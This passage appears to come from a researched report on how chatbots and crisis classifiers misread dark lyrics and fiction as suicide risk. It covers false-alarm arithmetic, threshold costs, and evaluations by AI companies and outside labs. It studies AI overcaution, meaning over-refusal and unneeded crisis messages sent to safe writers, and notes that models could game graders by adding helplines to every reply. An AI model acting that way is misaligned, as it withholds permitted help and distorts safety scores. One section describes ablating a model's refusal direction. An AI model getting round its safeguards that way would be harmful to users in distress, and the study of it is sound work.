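The researchers did not test what the metaphor field adds by itself. With the form, the whole system had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 99.7% on a set of 1,605 indirect posts. But a language model wrote all of these posts, and all of them were suicidal, so a detector that flagged every post would have scored 100%. The result suggests that the system rarely misses this kind of post, but it doesn't measure how often the system would flag a song by someone who is not at risk.

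In the other version of the second stage, three language models with different prompts vote, and BERT breaks ties. Under the most sensitive prompt, which the researchers call "bullish", "stories or metaphors about suffering" count as a sign of suicide risk. GPT-5 caught 99% of the indirect posts with that prompt and 52% with a more balanced one.

The extra sensitivity also led to false alarms. On ordinary Reddit posts, half of them safe, GPT-5's scores with the bullish prompt imply that about 45% of its flags were wrong. The other voters can overrule it, but its results show how much of the outcome depends on how the prompt tells a model to treat ambiguous text.

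### When grim words lead to a refusal

A chat model might also refuse a dark lyric when no classifier is involved and the model has not inferred that the writer is suicidal. Goel and colleagues, who ran the earlier experiments with labels and response protocols, also examined the internals of six open models to look for the mechanism behind refusals.

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Goel and colleagues averaged the activations for a set of generic harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

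> refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

The model is more likely to refuse a prompt whose activations lie further along this direction. The researchers left out every request about suicide or self-harm, so the direction could not simply reflect that topic.

The direction still predicted refusals of suicidal posts in the two models that refused most often. When a post that Llama-3.1-8B explicitly refused was paired with one it engaged with, the refused post lay further along the direction 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance. For Phi-4-mini, the range was 73% to 90%.

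The team then removed the direction from the activations of both models. On test sets weighted towards posts Llama had refused, its refusals fell from 30–39% to below 1%. Removing a random direction had a much smaller effect. At least in these two small models, then, refusing a person in distress partly involves the same mechanism as refusing a harmful request.

Goel and colleagues did not test creative writing. If the mechanism carries over to songs, the model's refusal to help the songwriter might be weak evidence of what it had inferred about her, because words about death could be enough to trigger a refusal.

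Switching off the refusal mechanism would be a poor fix. On the Reddit posts, removing Llama's refusal direction cut the share of replies that mentioned the risk of suicide or self-harm from 74% to 53%, and raised the share with at least one fault from 48% to 72%. The songwriter might get her verse more often, but the man would be using a model that was more likely to comply and less likely to mention the danger he was in.

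Less is known about how models represent self-harm itself. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) describes a "significant gap" in understanding where in a network such concepts form and whether their structure is consistent across models.

### What the training and test data leave out

A classifier is unlikely to learn to tell dark creative writing from real distress if its training data don't include that distinction, and a test that also lacks it won't reveal the problem. The two-stage detector's Reddit data consist of about 116,000 posts from r/SuicideWatch, labeled suicidal, and about as many from r/teenagers, labeled safe. A classifier can do very well on these data by telling crisis-forum posts from teenage chat. A verse about not wanting to wake has more in common with the crisis-forum posts, whether or not its writer is in distress.

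Nelson and colleagues tested Verily's filter on simulated messages that have a similar gap. All 900 safe messages were routine health chat, such as questions about a bill, while 91% of the 900 crisis messages expressed risk directly, as in "I want to kill myself". The filter therefore mostly had to distinguish explicit statements of risk from routine messages.

The filter's specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9% on a harder set of mental-health messages, which people had written for an NVIDIA safety dataset. Two clinicians reviewed the 794 messages and changed 55 labels, 26 from safe to unsafe and 29 from unsafe to safe.

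A dataset of dark poems would help only if its labels recorded whether the poets themselves were at risk. Crowdworkers can judge whether a verse sounds suicidal, and most would probably say that the songwriter's does, but they can't tell from the verse whether she is at risk.

### When the song is true

Some people at risk of suicide do express their distress in verse. Burnap and colleagues describe an earlier study of one person's tweets in the 24 hours before dying by suicide, which the person had tried to make rhyme. Over that period, the tweets focused less on the self and more on other people. They also contained more positive emotion, although the emotional change was not statistically significant. A detector that looks for the word "I" and negative emotion might have scored the last tweets lower than the first.

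Asking writers whether they are suicidal doesn't always settle the matter either. The two-stage voting paper cites a 2003 study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. A poem could be one of the few places where someone reveals suicidal thoughts they deny when asked.

A project that starts as fiction can also stop being fiction. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study was writing a screenplay with a chatbot, grew attached to a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings after the chatbot produced love letters. Another began with stories about cosmology and came to identify the chatbot with a mystical being from the texts. The summaries of these two cases don't mention suicide, but they show why a "fiction" label that was accurate early in a conversation may need to be rechecked later.

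Inferring a person's risk from a dark text is much harder. In *Fell on Black Days*, Conway, McGrain and Theodory (2023) analysed 215 songs by Chris Cornell, a grunge pioneer who struggled with mental illness and addiction and died by suicide, and classed 79% of them as predominantly negative. That fits what happened to him, but the researchers knew how he had died before they read the lyrics, and they studied only one man in a genre known for gloom. Many songwriters with equally bleak songs have not died by suicide.

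Researchers have also tried to classify lyricists as suicidal or non-suicidal by computer, in a 2013 paper cited in *Suicidal Ideation Detection* (2019). Even a reliable label would describe the artist, while a chatbot has to judge a single verse when a user sends it. A detector that flagged every predominantly negative Cornell song would have flagged about 170 of them without showing when he was in danger.

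## Where is the threshold set, and how many false alarms follow?

A company that sets the threshold for a self-harm classifier is choosing, roughly, how many safe people, like the songwriter, will see a helpline for each person at risk, like the man, who sees one. Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when nearly all the messages it reads come from people who are safe, as they do by OpenAI's estimates.

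### Why most alarms are false

Three numbers determine a classifier's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct. Sensitivity times the base rate gives the share of all messages that are true alarms. The false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, times the share of messages that are safe gives the share that are false alarms. The positive predictive value is the first product divided by the sum of the two:

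> positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Nelson and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992 for Verily's filter on their own simulated messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal ideation or intent, or 500 in every million. At the measured rates, the filter would flag 495 of those 500 and miss five. It would also flag 0.8% of the other 999,500, or about 8,000, so about 6% of its roughly 8,500 alarms would be right.

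This calculation, which combines two sources, is only illustrative, because Verily's filter also screens for other kinds of crisis and OpenAI counted messages, not people at risk. But the result would be similar for any filter this accurate at a base rate this low.

In Verily's own test, 99% of the flags were correct. Half of the test messages described a crisis, compared with one in 2,000 in the example, and that difference alone lowers the share of correct flags from 99% to 6%. Nelson and colleagues projected a similar fall, with 87% of the filter's flags correct if 5% of messages showed a crisis, and 38% if 0.5% did. OpenAI's estimate of how many messages show a crisis is a tenth of the lowest rate they tried.

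A drop in specificity does even more damage. On the harder messages in NVIDIA's dataset, the filter's specificity fell to 85.9% and its sensitivity was 98.2%. At those rates, a million ChatGPT messages would produce 491 true alarms and about 141,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 290 would be right.

OpenAI justifies tolerating some false positives by comparing detection to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, the company wrote, even a highly accurate test "may still flag more healthy people than sick ones".

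The 0.05% estimate is uncertain. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly, and that its estimates may change as its methods improve. A detector with a specificity of 99.95% would wrongly flag 0.05% of messages even if no users were at risk. False positives could therefore inflate the estimate, and OpenAI doesn't explain what correction, if any, it made for them.

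If a filter wrongly flagged 0.8% of safe messages and its errors were independent, someone who is safe and sends 100 messages a week would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm that week. But the errors wouldn't be independent, and some users would get far more of them than others. The songwriter keeps pasting versions of the same verse, so she might set off an alarm with every draft, while a user who asks only about recipes might never see one.

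False alarms can cluster this way even when average specificity is high. Suppose dark lyrics by safe writers made up 0.8% of all safe messages. A classifier that flagged every one of those lyrics, and no other safe message, would still have a specificity of 99.2%.

### Three filters on the same messages

Nelson and colleagues also ran two general-purpose filters, OpenAI's moderation model and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails model, on both sets of messages. The table applies each filter's measured error rates to a million messages, of which 500 are true cases at OpenAI's base rate.

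| Test messages | Filter | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's | Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 495 | 8,000 | 6% |
| Verily's | OpenAI | 41.9% | 99.9% | 210 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Verily's | NVIDIA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 380 | 244,000 | 0.2% |
| NVIDIA's | Verily | 98.2% | 85.9% | 491 | 141,000 | 0.3% |
| NVIDIA's | OpenAI | 88.2% | 89.9% | 441 | 101,000 | 0.4% |
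| NVIDIA's | NVIDIA | 90.7% | 88.6% | 454 | 114,000 | 0.4% |

On Verily's messages, OpenAI's filter has the highest share of correct alarms because it flags so few messages, but it would miss 290 of the 500 true cases. Some of those misses occur because it has no category for neglect, and it caught only 10% of the neglect messages. It also missed about a third of the messages about suicide, even though most of the crisis messages in this set were blunt.

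The 17% figure is also uncertain. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged one of the 900 safe messages, but the study's margin of error allows for a specificity as low as 99.4%. At that rate, a million messages would produce 6,000 false alarms, and only 3% of alarms would be right. The specificities of OpenAI's and Verily's filters on these messages did not differ significantly, but at a base rate of one in 2,000, the small gap between them is the difference between 1,000 false alarms and 8,000.

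The three filters' results are much closer on NVIDIA's messages, and Nelson and colleagues found no significant difference in specificity. NVIDIA had used some of those messages to train its filter, which may inflate that filter's result. All but one of the researchers work for Verily and own shares in it.

Based on the first two rows, switching from OpenAI's filter to Verily's would catch about 285 more true cases and raise about 7,000 more false alarms, or about 25 for each additional person caught. That is easy to justify if the alarm is a banner that the songwriter can dismiss in a second, but much harder if each alarm ends her conversation.

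Nelson and colleagues concluded that when crises are rare, people should check the alarms from a filter like theirs rather than let it act alone. A hospital might manage that, but a chatbot that handled 100 million messages a day would raise about 850,000 alarms daily at the rates in the first row. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about 14,000 hours a day.

### A second check by software

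A second model can do some of the checking instead. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the health company Sword Health. A lightweight classifier reads the user's message and the earlier conversation. If it flags the message, a reasoning model looks for signs of a false positive, such as metaphor, exaggeration, or reflection on past events with no indication of current risk.

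On human-written prompts from NVIDIA's dataset, the two steps together had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.98. At OpenAI's base rate, they would raise 440 true alarms and 20,000 false ones in a million messages. Compared with Verily's filter on the same dataset, the system would raise about 121,000 fewer false alarms and miss about 51 more people, or one more person for every 2,400 false alarms avoided. This comparison is rough because the two teams selected and labelled the prompts differently, and each company tested its own product.

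On these figures, Verily's filter is still the better choice for someone who thinks a missed case is 10,000 times worse than an unneeded banner, but Sword's is better for someone who thinks it is 100 times worse. The second check looks for metaphor, among other things, so it may help songwriters more than most users, but it could also clear the man's verse for the same reason.

Sword's system identified 91% of the simulated conversations that clinicians had labelled as showing a risk of self-harm, and it raised no false alarms for self-harm. But in 21% of all the risky conversations, including those about harming others, it flagged the risk two or more turns after the clinicians did. A conversation can therefore count as a correct detection even if the chatbot first gave someone at risk two replies about rhyme.

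### An audit of real conversations

The makers of Ash, the mental-health app with the two-stage detector, have audited real conversations, which are better evidence than simulated ones. Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 conversations at random from a pool of 20,000. Clinicians reviewed them without knowing what any software had flagged, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language-model judge had flagged all six, plus five others, so its positive predictive value was 55% (6 of 11) and its specificity was 99.2%.

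This judge is an audit tool, separate from the classifier that triggers Ash's banner. It read each conversation four times after the fact, and a conversation counted as flagged if the judge detected a risk in at least three readings. Its five false flags could take up a clinician's time, but no user saw a helpline because of them.

The judge has almost the same specificity as Verily's filter had on Verily's messages, yet 55% of the judge's flags were right, compared with 6% in the ChatGPT example. This is mainly because the base rate was higher. One in 100 of the sampled Ash conversations contained a true case, which is unsurprising for a mental-health app. With the same error rates and a base rate of one in 2,000, about 6% of the judge's flags would be right. The judge's sensitivity is also uncertain because the sample had only six true cases, and it could be as low as 54%.

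Stamatis and colleagues raised the threshold partway through their audit. For 10,000 conversations from September 2025, one positive reading out of four was enough for a flag, and the judge flagged 576. Ash's own classifier had already caught 300 of these, so the other 276 went to clinicians, who confirmed 45. The clinicians could not keep up with the false flags. For 10,000 conversations from December, the team required three positive readings. The judge flagged 224, of which 68 went to clinicians, who confirmed 35.

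The share of reviewed conversations with a real risk thus rose from 16% to 51%, though the judge and its instructions stayed the same. In the September data, the stricter rule would have dropped 318 conversations that had only one or two positive readings. Clinicians found no case among these in which a user at risk had gone without crisis resources, though the true rate could still be as high as 0.9%. The three failures that the audit found all had at least three positive readings.

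Hospitals also set thresholds partly by how much work their staff can handle. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, a study of suicide-risk models, describes health-system leaders weighing accuracy against capacity, the effectiveness of the intervention and its cost. They may flag only visits with risk scores in the top 1%. A chatbot company that did the same with messages would flag 10,000 of every million. At OpenAI's base rate, only 500 of the million would be true cases, so even with perfect ranking, only 5% of the flags would be correct.

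### Thresholds written in words

Stamatis and colleagues also set a threshold for the Ash judge, using words instead of a number. They wrote in its instructions that "false positives are deeply harmful" because a wrong flag is jarring, damages trust and makes users feel misunderstood. They also wrote that people with suicidal thoughts often express them indirectly, and that missing them can have "huge adverse consequences". In ambiguous conversations, the judge is meant to lean towards flagging if it sees a concerning pattern and away from flagging if it doesn't.

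One example in those instructions, "Sometimes I wish I wouldn't wake up", is very close to the songwriter's last line. The example justifies a flag when it comes with another warning sign, such as hopelessness, a goodbye or a tone of resignation. The narrator of her verse was already tired a year ago, which could easily pass for resignation. The instructions also list statements that shouldn't lead to a flag, including metaphor, exaggeration and musings about the meaning of life. Songs and stories are not on the list, so the judge would have to decide whether her verse counts as metaphor.

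The choice of model can change the threshold even when the instructions are the same. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which presents an AI judge for the psychological safety of chatbots, compared three general models on the same 3,000 items. Claude flagged a crisis in 16.2% of them, Gemini in 12.0% and GPT-5 in 10.7%. The three disagreed about whether there was a crisis on only 6.8% of the items. But a company that replaced GPT-5 with Claude would get about 50% more flags, even if it hadn't meant to be more cautious.

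The same paper calls the crisis flag a "smoke alarm" that should err towards false positives, since a false positive "costs a human a second look". That holds when a tool sends its flags to a reviewer. If the tool instead messages the user about how much pain she is in, without any review, the false positive burdens her directly.

### How much worse is a missed case?

Whether 6% is an acceptable share of correct alarms depends on what each alarm does. Let p be the probability that a user is at risk, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed case. Responding to a user who turns out to be safe costs C_FP, so the average cost of responding is (1 − p) × C_FP. Staying silent with a user who turns out to be at risk costs C_FN, so the average cost of silence is p × C_FN. Responding is the better choice when silence costs more, which is when:

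> p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is 100 times worse than a needless banner, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. If the response is 20 times more intrusive than a banner, and a miss is as bad as before, the threshold rises to 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%. Both ratios are invented, and people will disagree about them, but anyone who sets a threshold implicitly chooses such a ratio.

Medical researchers use the same rule. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so a patient should have the procedure if the risk of cancer is above 20%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* applies the rule in reverse. A man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times worse than an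 unneeded biopsy. By the same logic, a company that showed a banner to everyone with at least a 0.1% chance of being at risk would be treating a miss as about 1,000 times worse than a needless banner.

Verily's filter gives only a yes or a no, so every message it flags can be treated as having the same 6% chance of being a true case. That is high enough to justify the banner but too low to justify the more intrusive response. In a million messages, 8,000 needless banners would do 8,000 units of harm, while catching 495 people would prevent 49,500 units. With the intrusive response, the same false alarms would do 160,000 units of harm. If the filter had the lower specificity measured on NVIDIA's messages, even the banner would do more harm than good, with 141,000 shown needlessly to reach 491 people.

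This calculation overstates the banner's benefit because it assumes that showing one prevents all the harm of a missed case, and the man could ignore it. If a banner helps only one in ten of the people who need it, showing it prevents a tenth as much harm, and the threshold rises from 1% to 9%. A filter whose alarms are right 6% of the time would then no longer justify a banner. A more intrusive response might be more effective, which would narrow the gap between the two thresholds.

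Some medical estimates fall in the same range as these invented ones. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) cites an analysis of primary care in the United States that estimated how accurate a prediction model would have to be for an intervention to be worth its cost. At a specificity of 95%, at least 0.8% of flagged patients would have to go on to attempt suicide to justify safety planning and phone calls, and at least 1.7% to justify cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources. A separate analysis in England found that a risk tool for people with severe mental illness, used with a threshold of 1%, saved money and slightly improved health.

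Seyedsalehi and Fazel conclude that a model has no single best threshold, and that a low predictive value may be acceptable if being flagged does no harm and the help has other benefits. Their argument supports a banner that people can close, but it depends on the flag being harmless, which many users who receive unwanted crisis messages dispute.

Anthropic would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone who needs it, but it doesn't quantify the harm of either error. Since its banner is easy to dismiss, C_FP is small and a low threshold is reasonable. However, the company doesn't say how many unneeded banners it would accept for each needed one, so outsiders can't tell whether its threshold matches its reasoning. OpenAI doesn't specify what would count as overreacting in ordinary conversations either, and its May 2026 post gives no false-alarm rate.

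### When a score is not a probability

The cost rule requires a probability, but a classifier's score may not be one. If scores are well calibrated, nine in ten users whose messages score 0.9 are at risk. Two models can rank risky messages above safe ones equally well but differ greatly in calibration. Seyedsalehi and Fazel write that poor calibration can lead doctors to treat too many patients or too few, and that research on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked calibration.

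Training data can cause false alarms by making a classifier's scores too high for the setting where it is used. Suppose a classifier was trained on a balanced collection, like the Reddit posts of which half came from a suicide forum, and its scores were well calibrated on that collection. A score of 0.9 there means odds of 9 to 1 that the post is suicidal. The odds were even before the text was considered, so the text raised them ninefold. On ChatGPT, OpenAI's base rate puts the starting odds at about 1 to 2,000. The same ninefold increase gives odds of 9 to 2,000, or a probability of about 0.45%.

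So a message with a score of 0.9 wouldn't reach even the 1% threshold for a banner, which requires a score of about 0.95. The response with the 17% threshold requires about 0.9975. A developer who left the threshold at 0.5 would flag messages even when their writers were no more likely than the average user to be at risk.

The calculation assumes that risky and safe messages on ChatGPT resemble those on Reddit, which is doubtful. Real products may also correct their scores for the base rate. Checking calibration directly would require knowing how many users with a given score were actually at risk, which their messages alone may not show.

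### One threshold for every response

A chatbot that has several ways to respond needs several thresholds. Suppose that one in 20 people (5%) who send a verse like the songwriter's, with no other context, is at risk like the man. The other 19, like the songwriter, are not.

With a single threshold of 1%, all 20 would trigger every response the chatbot has, including the one that is 20 times as intrusive as a banner. That response alone would do 380 units of harm to the 19 safe writers, to avoid a miss that would do 100. With a single threshold of 17%, none of the 20 would get even a banner. That would spare the 19 a total of 19 units of harm but leave the man with no response, which would do 100. Separate thresholds avoid both mistakes because all 20 get the banner, while the stronger response waits for more evidence, such as an earlier message in which the man described a plan.

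Some products already work roughly this way. Google has two help panels for Gemini, which respond to different levels of apparent risk. OpenAI adds a stricter step, human review, before it contacts anyone outside the chat. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a small trained team reviews a teenager's case when the software detects possible self-harm, and the company alerts the parents if there are signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a similar review before the company notifies a person the user has chosen.

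OpenAI acknowledged that it might sometimes alert parents "when there isn't real danger", but considered that better than staying silent. An alert to a parent is far more intrusive than a banner, so it is justified only if the evidence of risk is much stronger or OpenAI expects the alert to do much more good.

Human review can supply some of that evidence. Suppose reviewers correctly judge 95% of both the true and the false alarms among the 8,500 from Verily's filter. They would pass on about 470 true alarms and 400 false ones, so more than half of those would be right, up from 6%. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the filter's. A reviewer who sees only the songwriter's four lines has the same words that misled the filter, and would need the surrounding messages or an answer from her to do much better.

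## How often do chatbots misread creative work?

A filter's error rate doesn't show how often a chatbot mishandles a song, because the chat model can write a good verse despite a false flag, or misread lines that no filter flagged. AI companies and outside researchers have also tested chatbots' replies in tens of thousands of conversations about suicide. Their main results show how often models refuse safe requests and how well they respond to people at risk, but not the share of writers who aren't at risk whose songs or stories a chatbot mistakes for their own distress.

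### What Anthropic's tests count

In December 2025, Anthropic described tests on three groups of synthetic single messages about suicide and self-harm. The clearly concerning messages included requests for details of methods from users in crisis. The benign messages covered topics such as suicide-prevention research. The ambiguous messages, in which the user's intent was unclear, included fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress.

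Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clearly concerning messages and refused 0.075% of the benign ones, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic gave no score for the ambiguous group, where the songwriter's request belongs.

That group is hard to score. If a test message contains only her four lines and a request for a second verse, a grader can't tell from it whether a helpline number is the right reply. A company could still publish how often its model wrote the verse, added a helpline number or asked a question, without calling any of these correct.

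Anthropic's longer test conversations are closer to the songwriter's situation. The company checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions, offered resources "without being overbearing", and avoided both over-refusing and over-sharing. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of these scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. Either an overbearing reply to a poem or a missed crisis could count as a failure, and the published scores don't separate the two.

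Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, defines over-refusal as the share of benign prompts "with which the model declined to engage". On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each refused 0.45% of benign prompts about suicide and self-harm, and Fable 5 refused 0.43%. Without its system prompt, none of the four refused more than 0.15%, so the test shows little difference between the models.

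Anthropic still uses ambiguous prompts in its testing, but its self-harm results don't include a separate score for them. The figures may also have changed since September, because Anthropic announced a newer version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Why the scores are hard to compare

For the 2026 conversations, Anthropic's policy experts wrote a persona, objectives and tactics for each simulated user, and Claude Opus 4.6 played the users. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Fable 5.1 scored 60% without a system prompt, well below the 86% Opus 4.5 scored without one in 2025. Anthropic routinely updates its evaluations, which shifts older models' scores, so the gap doesn't mean Claude got worse.

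Changes in grading can greatly affect scores. *Section 8*, a set of third-party notes on an earlier Anthropic system card, lists scores of 94% for Claude Mythos Preview and 64% for Opus 4.6 on this kind of test. The notes attribute the improvement to updated graders that check for crisis referrals, among other things. If a grader rewards referrals even when the user doesn't need one, a model could raise its score by including a helpline number whenever it responds to a request for a sad song.

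Anthropic's reviewers also considered it an improvement that Mythos 5.1 asks about suicidal thoughts more readily. A songwriter might disagree after being asked about them with each of five drafts, but the published scores don't show how often that happens.

The margins of error for Fable 5.1 are about what 45 to 50 independent conversations would produce, if they are ordinary 95% intervals. If all 50 simulated users were healthy songwriters and the model had a 2% chance of misreading each one, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that the test found no false alarms.

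Low refusal rates can also coincide with worse handling of real distress. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but also "some regressions" in how they responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. The company said updates to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed these problems. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, objected that Anthropic had disclosed the safety regressions quietly "beneath a reassuring headline". It also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

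### What OpenAI's scores leave out

OpenAI's October 2025 model scored 91% on deliberately difficult conversations, so the score doesn't mean that 9% of ordinary replies about suicide went wrong. OpenAI warned against reading its error rates that way. In a separate comparison on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from that model than from GPT-4o.

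"Undesired" could cover both lecturing a novelist and ignoring a user's suicide plan. OpenAI did not break the figure down, so the improvement could have come entirely from fewer missed crises, even if false alarms became more common.

The measures for GPT-5.5 seem to have a similar limit. *GPT 5.5*, a review of the system card by the commentator Mowshowitz, found no improvement in the mental health and self-harm scores and says they measure only whether the model broke policy. A reply that finishes the songwriter's verse and then pleads with her to stay safe probably breaks no policy, so it would pass.

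### Tests in which the users are at risk

The largest of these evaluations looks at creative writing by users in crisis. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 such users and 77 variants of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

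In results published in August 2026, Transluce found almost no cases of newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. But recent models would still help with creative writing when details suggested it might be about the user's own death. Transluce calls this a "gray area". It is one of seven behaviours, out of 14 in total, whose effects on people in crisis are less clear.

In Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says that models "aren't great at detecting that". She also described a friend who had shared suicide fiction that Claude had been writing, which included Claude's prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

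These findings are evidence that chatbots miss real cases, which gives developers a reason to make models flag dark fiction more often. A developer could improve its results on this behaviour by having its model treat every bleak poem as a personal disclosure. The simulated users were in crisis, so the same results wouldn't show the harm to a healthy songwriter.

Transluce also compared chatbot apps with the versions available through an API, which lets developers use a model in their own software. It found that, apart from resource banners, models were not generally safer in the apps. This contrasts with the 34-point gain Anthropic measured when it added the Claude.ai system prompt, although the two evaluations used different conversations and scored different behaviours. Tests run only through an API would miss false alarms in which an app shows a banner beside a song.

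*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller evaluation that used 2,046 test messages from 12 public mental-health datasets. A language model sorted the messages into six categories of crisis and a "no crisis" category. Five chatbots then answered each message three times, and another automated judge rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

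The researchers found that all five models relied heavily on formulaic replies, handled indirect signs of risk poorly, and often gave answers that didn't fit the user's context. The songwriter could say that the reply she got was formulaic and didn't fit her context. But the five models, which include GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 Fast, are old by late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

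The study's labelling model would probably also mislabel her last line as suicidal ideation, because the study's definition includes passive wishes such as "I wish I didn't exist" and the model assigns a category from the message alone. A judge working from that label could then give full marks to the reply that offered sympathy for her pain.

### The unwanted message that a refusal count misses

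A model can write the verse and still treat the songwriter as a patient. The table compares what a refusal count would record with what happened to her:

| Reply to the songwriter | Counts as a refusal? | Treats her as at risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A second verse | No | No |
| A second verse, then a plea to stay safe and a helpline number | No | Yes |
| A verse in which the narrator decides to wake up after all | No | Possibly |
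| A question about whether the song is personal, with the verse to follow | Depends on the judge | It asks without assuming |
| A helpline number and no verse | Yes | Yes |

Over-refusal benchmarks that count only refusals miss replies that fulfill the request but wrongly tell the writer they are in pain. Suppose 1,000 healthy songwriters ask a model for a second verse. It refuses five, gives 200 a verse with a paragraph about how much pain they are in, and gives the other 795 only a verse. Its refusal rate is 0.5%, about the same as Fable 5.1's on benign requests, even though it misread a fifth of the writers as suffering. These numbers are invented, but a published refusal rate of 0.5% would be consistent with them.

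In the third row, the writer asked for a song about despair and got a hopeful verse about recovery. This mismatch is easy to miss. The verse contains no helpline number or expression of concern, so a test that searched for those would pass it. A judge has to compare the verse with the request to catch the mismatch.

Partial help is also hard to count, because a yes-or-no count has to record it as either help or refusal. In Anthropic's election tests, a user asked for a scene for a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places. Mythos 5.1 engaged with the scene but declined to write the caller's script, because the script would work just as well outside the novel. In a self-harm case, the model might write a full chapter but leave out the method, and many novelists would accept that.

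In PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, researchers noted that a chatbot might refuse to answer because of a word like "firearm", without understanding the suicide-related context. If a chatbot refuses a scene with a gun in it, the refusal could therefore be a false alarm about weapons rather than suicide.

A single score also hides mixed replies to people at risk. According to Axios, Transluce found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response. A model may urge the user to seek support and still write the suicide-related story they asked for. The reply to the man passes if a judge checks only for a helpline, and the reply to the songwriter passes if a judge checks only for a refusal.

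### A test that would measure it

If testers simulated the users, they would know which writers are not at risk. Bentley, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe VERA-MH, an automated evaluation in which one model plays users with set risk levels and another scores the chatbot against a rubric developed by clinicians and academic experts. Because the designers assign the risk, they can tell when a chatbot has misjudged it.

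A test of creative false alarms could use the same method with matched texts, varying the form of the text and the state of the writer separately:

| | The writer is safe | The writer is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lyric | A songwriter drafting a second verse | A man who means every word |
| Plain first-person prose | A memoirist copying out a diary entry from twenty years ago | Someone describing tonight |

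A chatbot that sends helpline numbers to both of the safe writers is reacting to the dark content. If it sends them only to the memoirist, it may have learned to treat anything that rhymes as safe, and the main concern is then the man.

Some of the matched conversations should include clues outside the creative text, such as talk of rhyme schemes or of giving away a guitar. Others should be identical word for word, so that no chatbot could tell the two writers apart. The identical pairs should test whether one reply would serve both people.

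The conversations also need several turns. The songwriter might paste a second draft with only "Better?", then explain that the song is for a character. A good chatbot would then stop treating the lyrics as a possible sign of risk. In another conversation, the writer might begin by writing about a character and later say that the character is him. The chatbot should then treat the risk as higher.

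Testers could borrow a technique from Anthropic to see whether a model recovers from a false alarm. In a 2025 stress test, the company had newer Claude models take over partway through real conversations in which users had described mental-health struggles to older ones. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. In a version for creative writing, an older model would tell the songwriter how much pain she was in, and she would reply, "It's a song". The newer model would take over from there, and testers would see whether it apologized and wrote the verse or repeated the helpline number.

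Testers should score detection and response separately. For detection, testers with access to the system could record whether the classifier fired. They could also ask a copy of the chat model, after each reply, to estimate how likely the user was to be at risk, though this estimate might not match what had shaped the reply. For the response, judges would record whether the writer received the verse, whether it kept its mood, and whether the reply said the writer was in distress, asked about distress or offered resources. Developers could then use both scores to see which of the two to fix.

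One simple summary shows whether a chatbot distinguishes the two kinds of writer:

> difference = share of at-risk writers who get a given response − share of safe writers who get it

A chatbot that pleads with 90% of at-risk writers and 85% of safe ones has a difference of 5 percentage points. One that pleads with 80% and 10% reaches fewer people at risk but has a difference of 70 points. On the identical conversations, the difference should be close to zero for every chatbot, and a large value would suggest a fault in the test. Results should include both shares as well as the difference, because estimating how many alarms would be false in real use requires both shares and a base rate.

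Measuring a rare error takes a large sample. If testers run 300 independent conversations with safe writers and find no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. When false alarms are this rare, mistakes by an automated judge can distort the count. Suppose a chatbot misreads 10 of 1,000 safe writers, and the judge catches all 10 but also wrongly marks 2% of the good replies. About 20 of the roughly 30 replies it marked would be its own errors, so people would need to read all of them.

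Much of what this test needs already exists. Transluce has released its transcripts, simulated users and scoring rubrics, and Schwettmann told Axios that Transluce planned to open-source its evaluation tools by the end of 2026. Researchers could add healthy songwriters and novelists to the simulated users. They would have to run the test in the chatbot apps as well as through an API, and record banners and changes of model.

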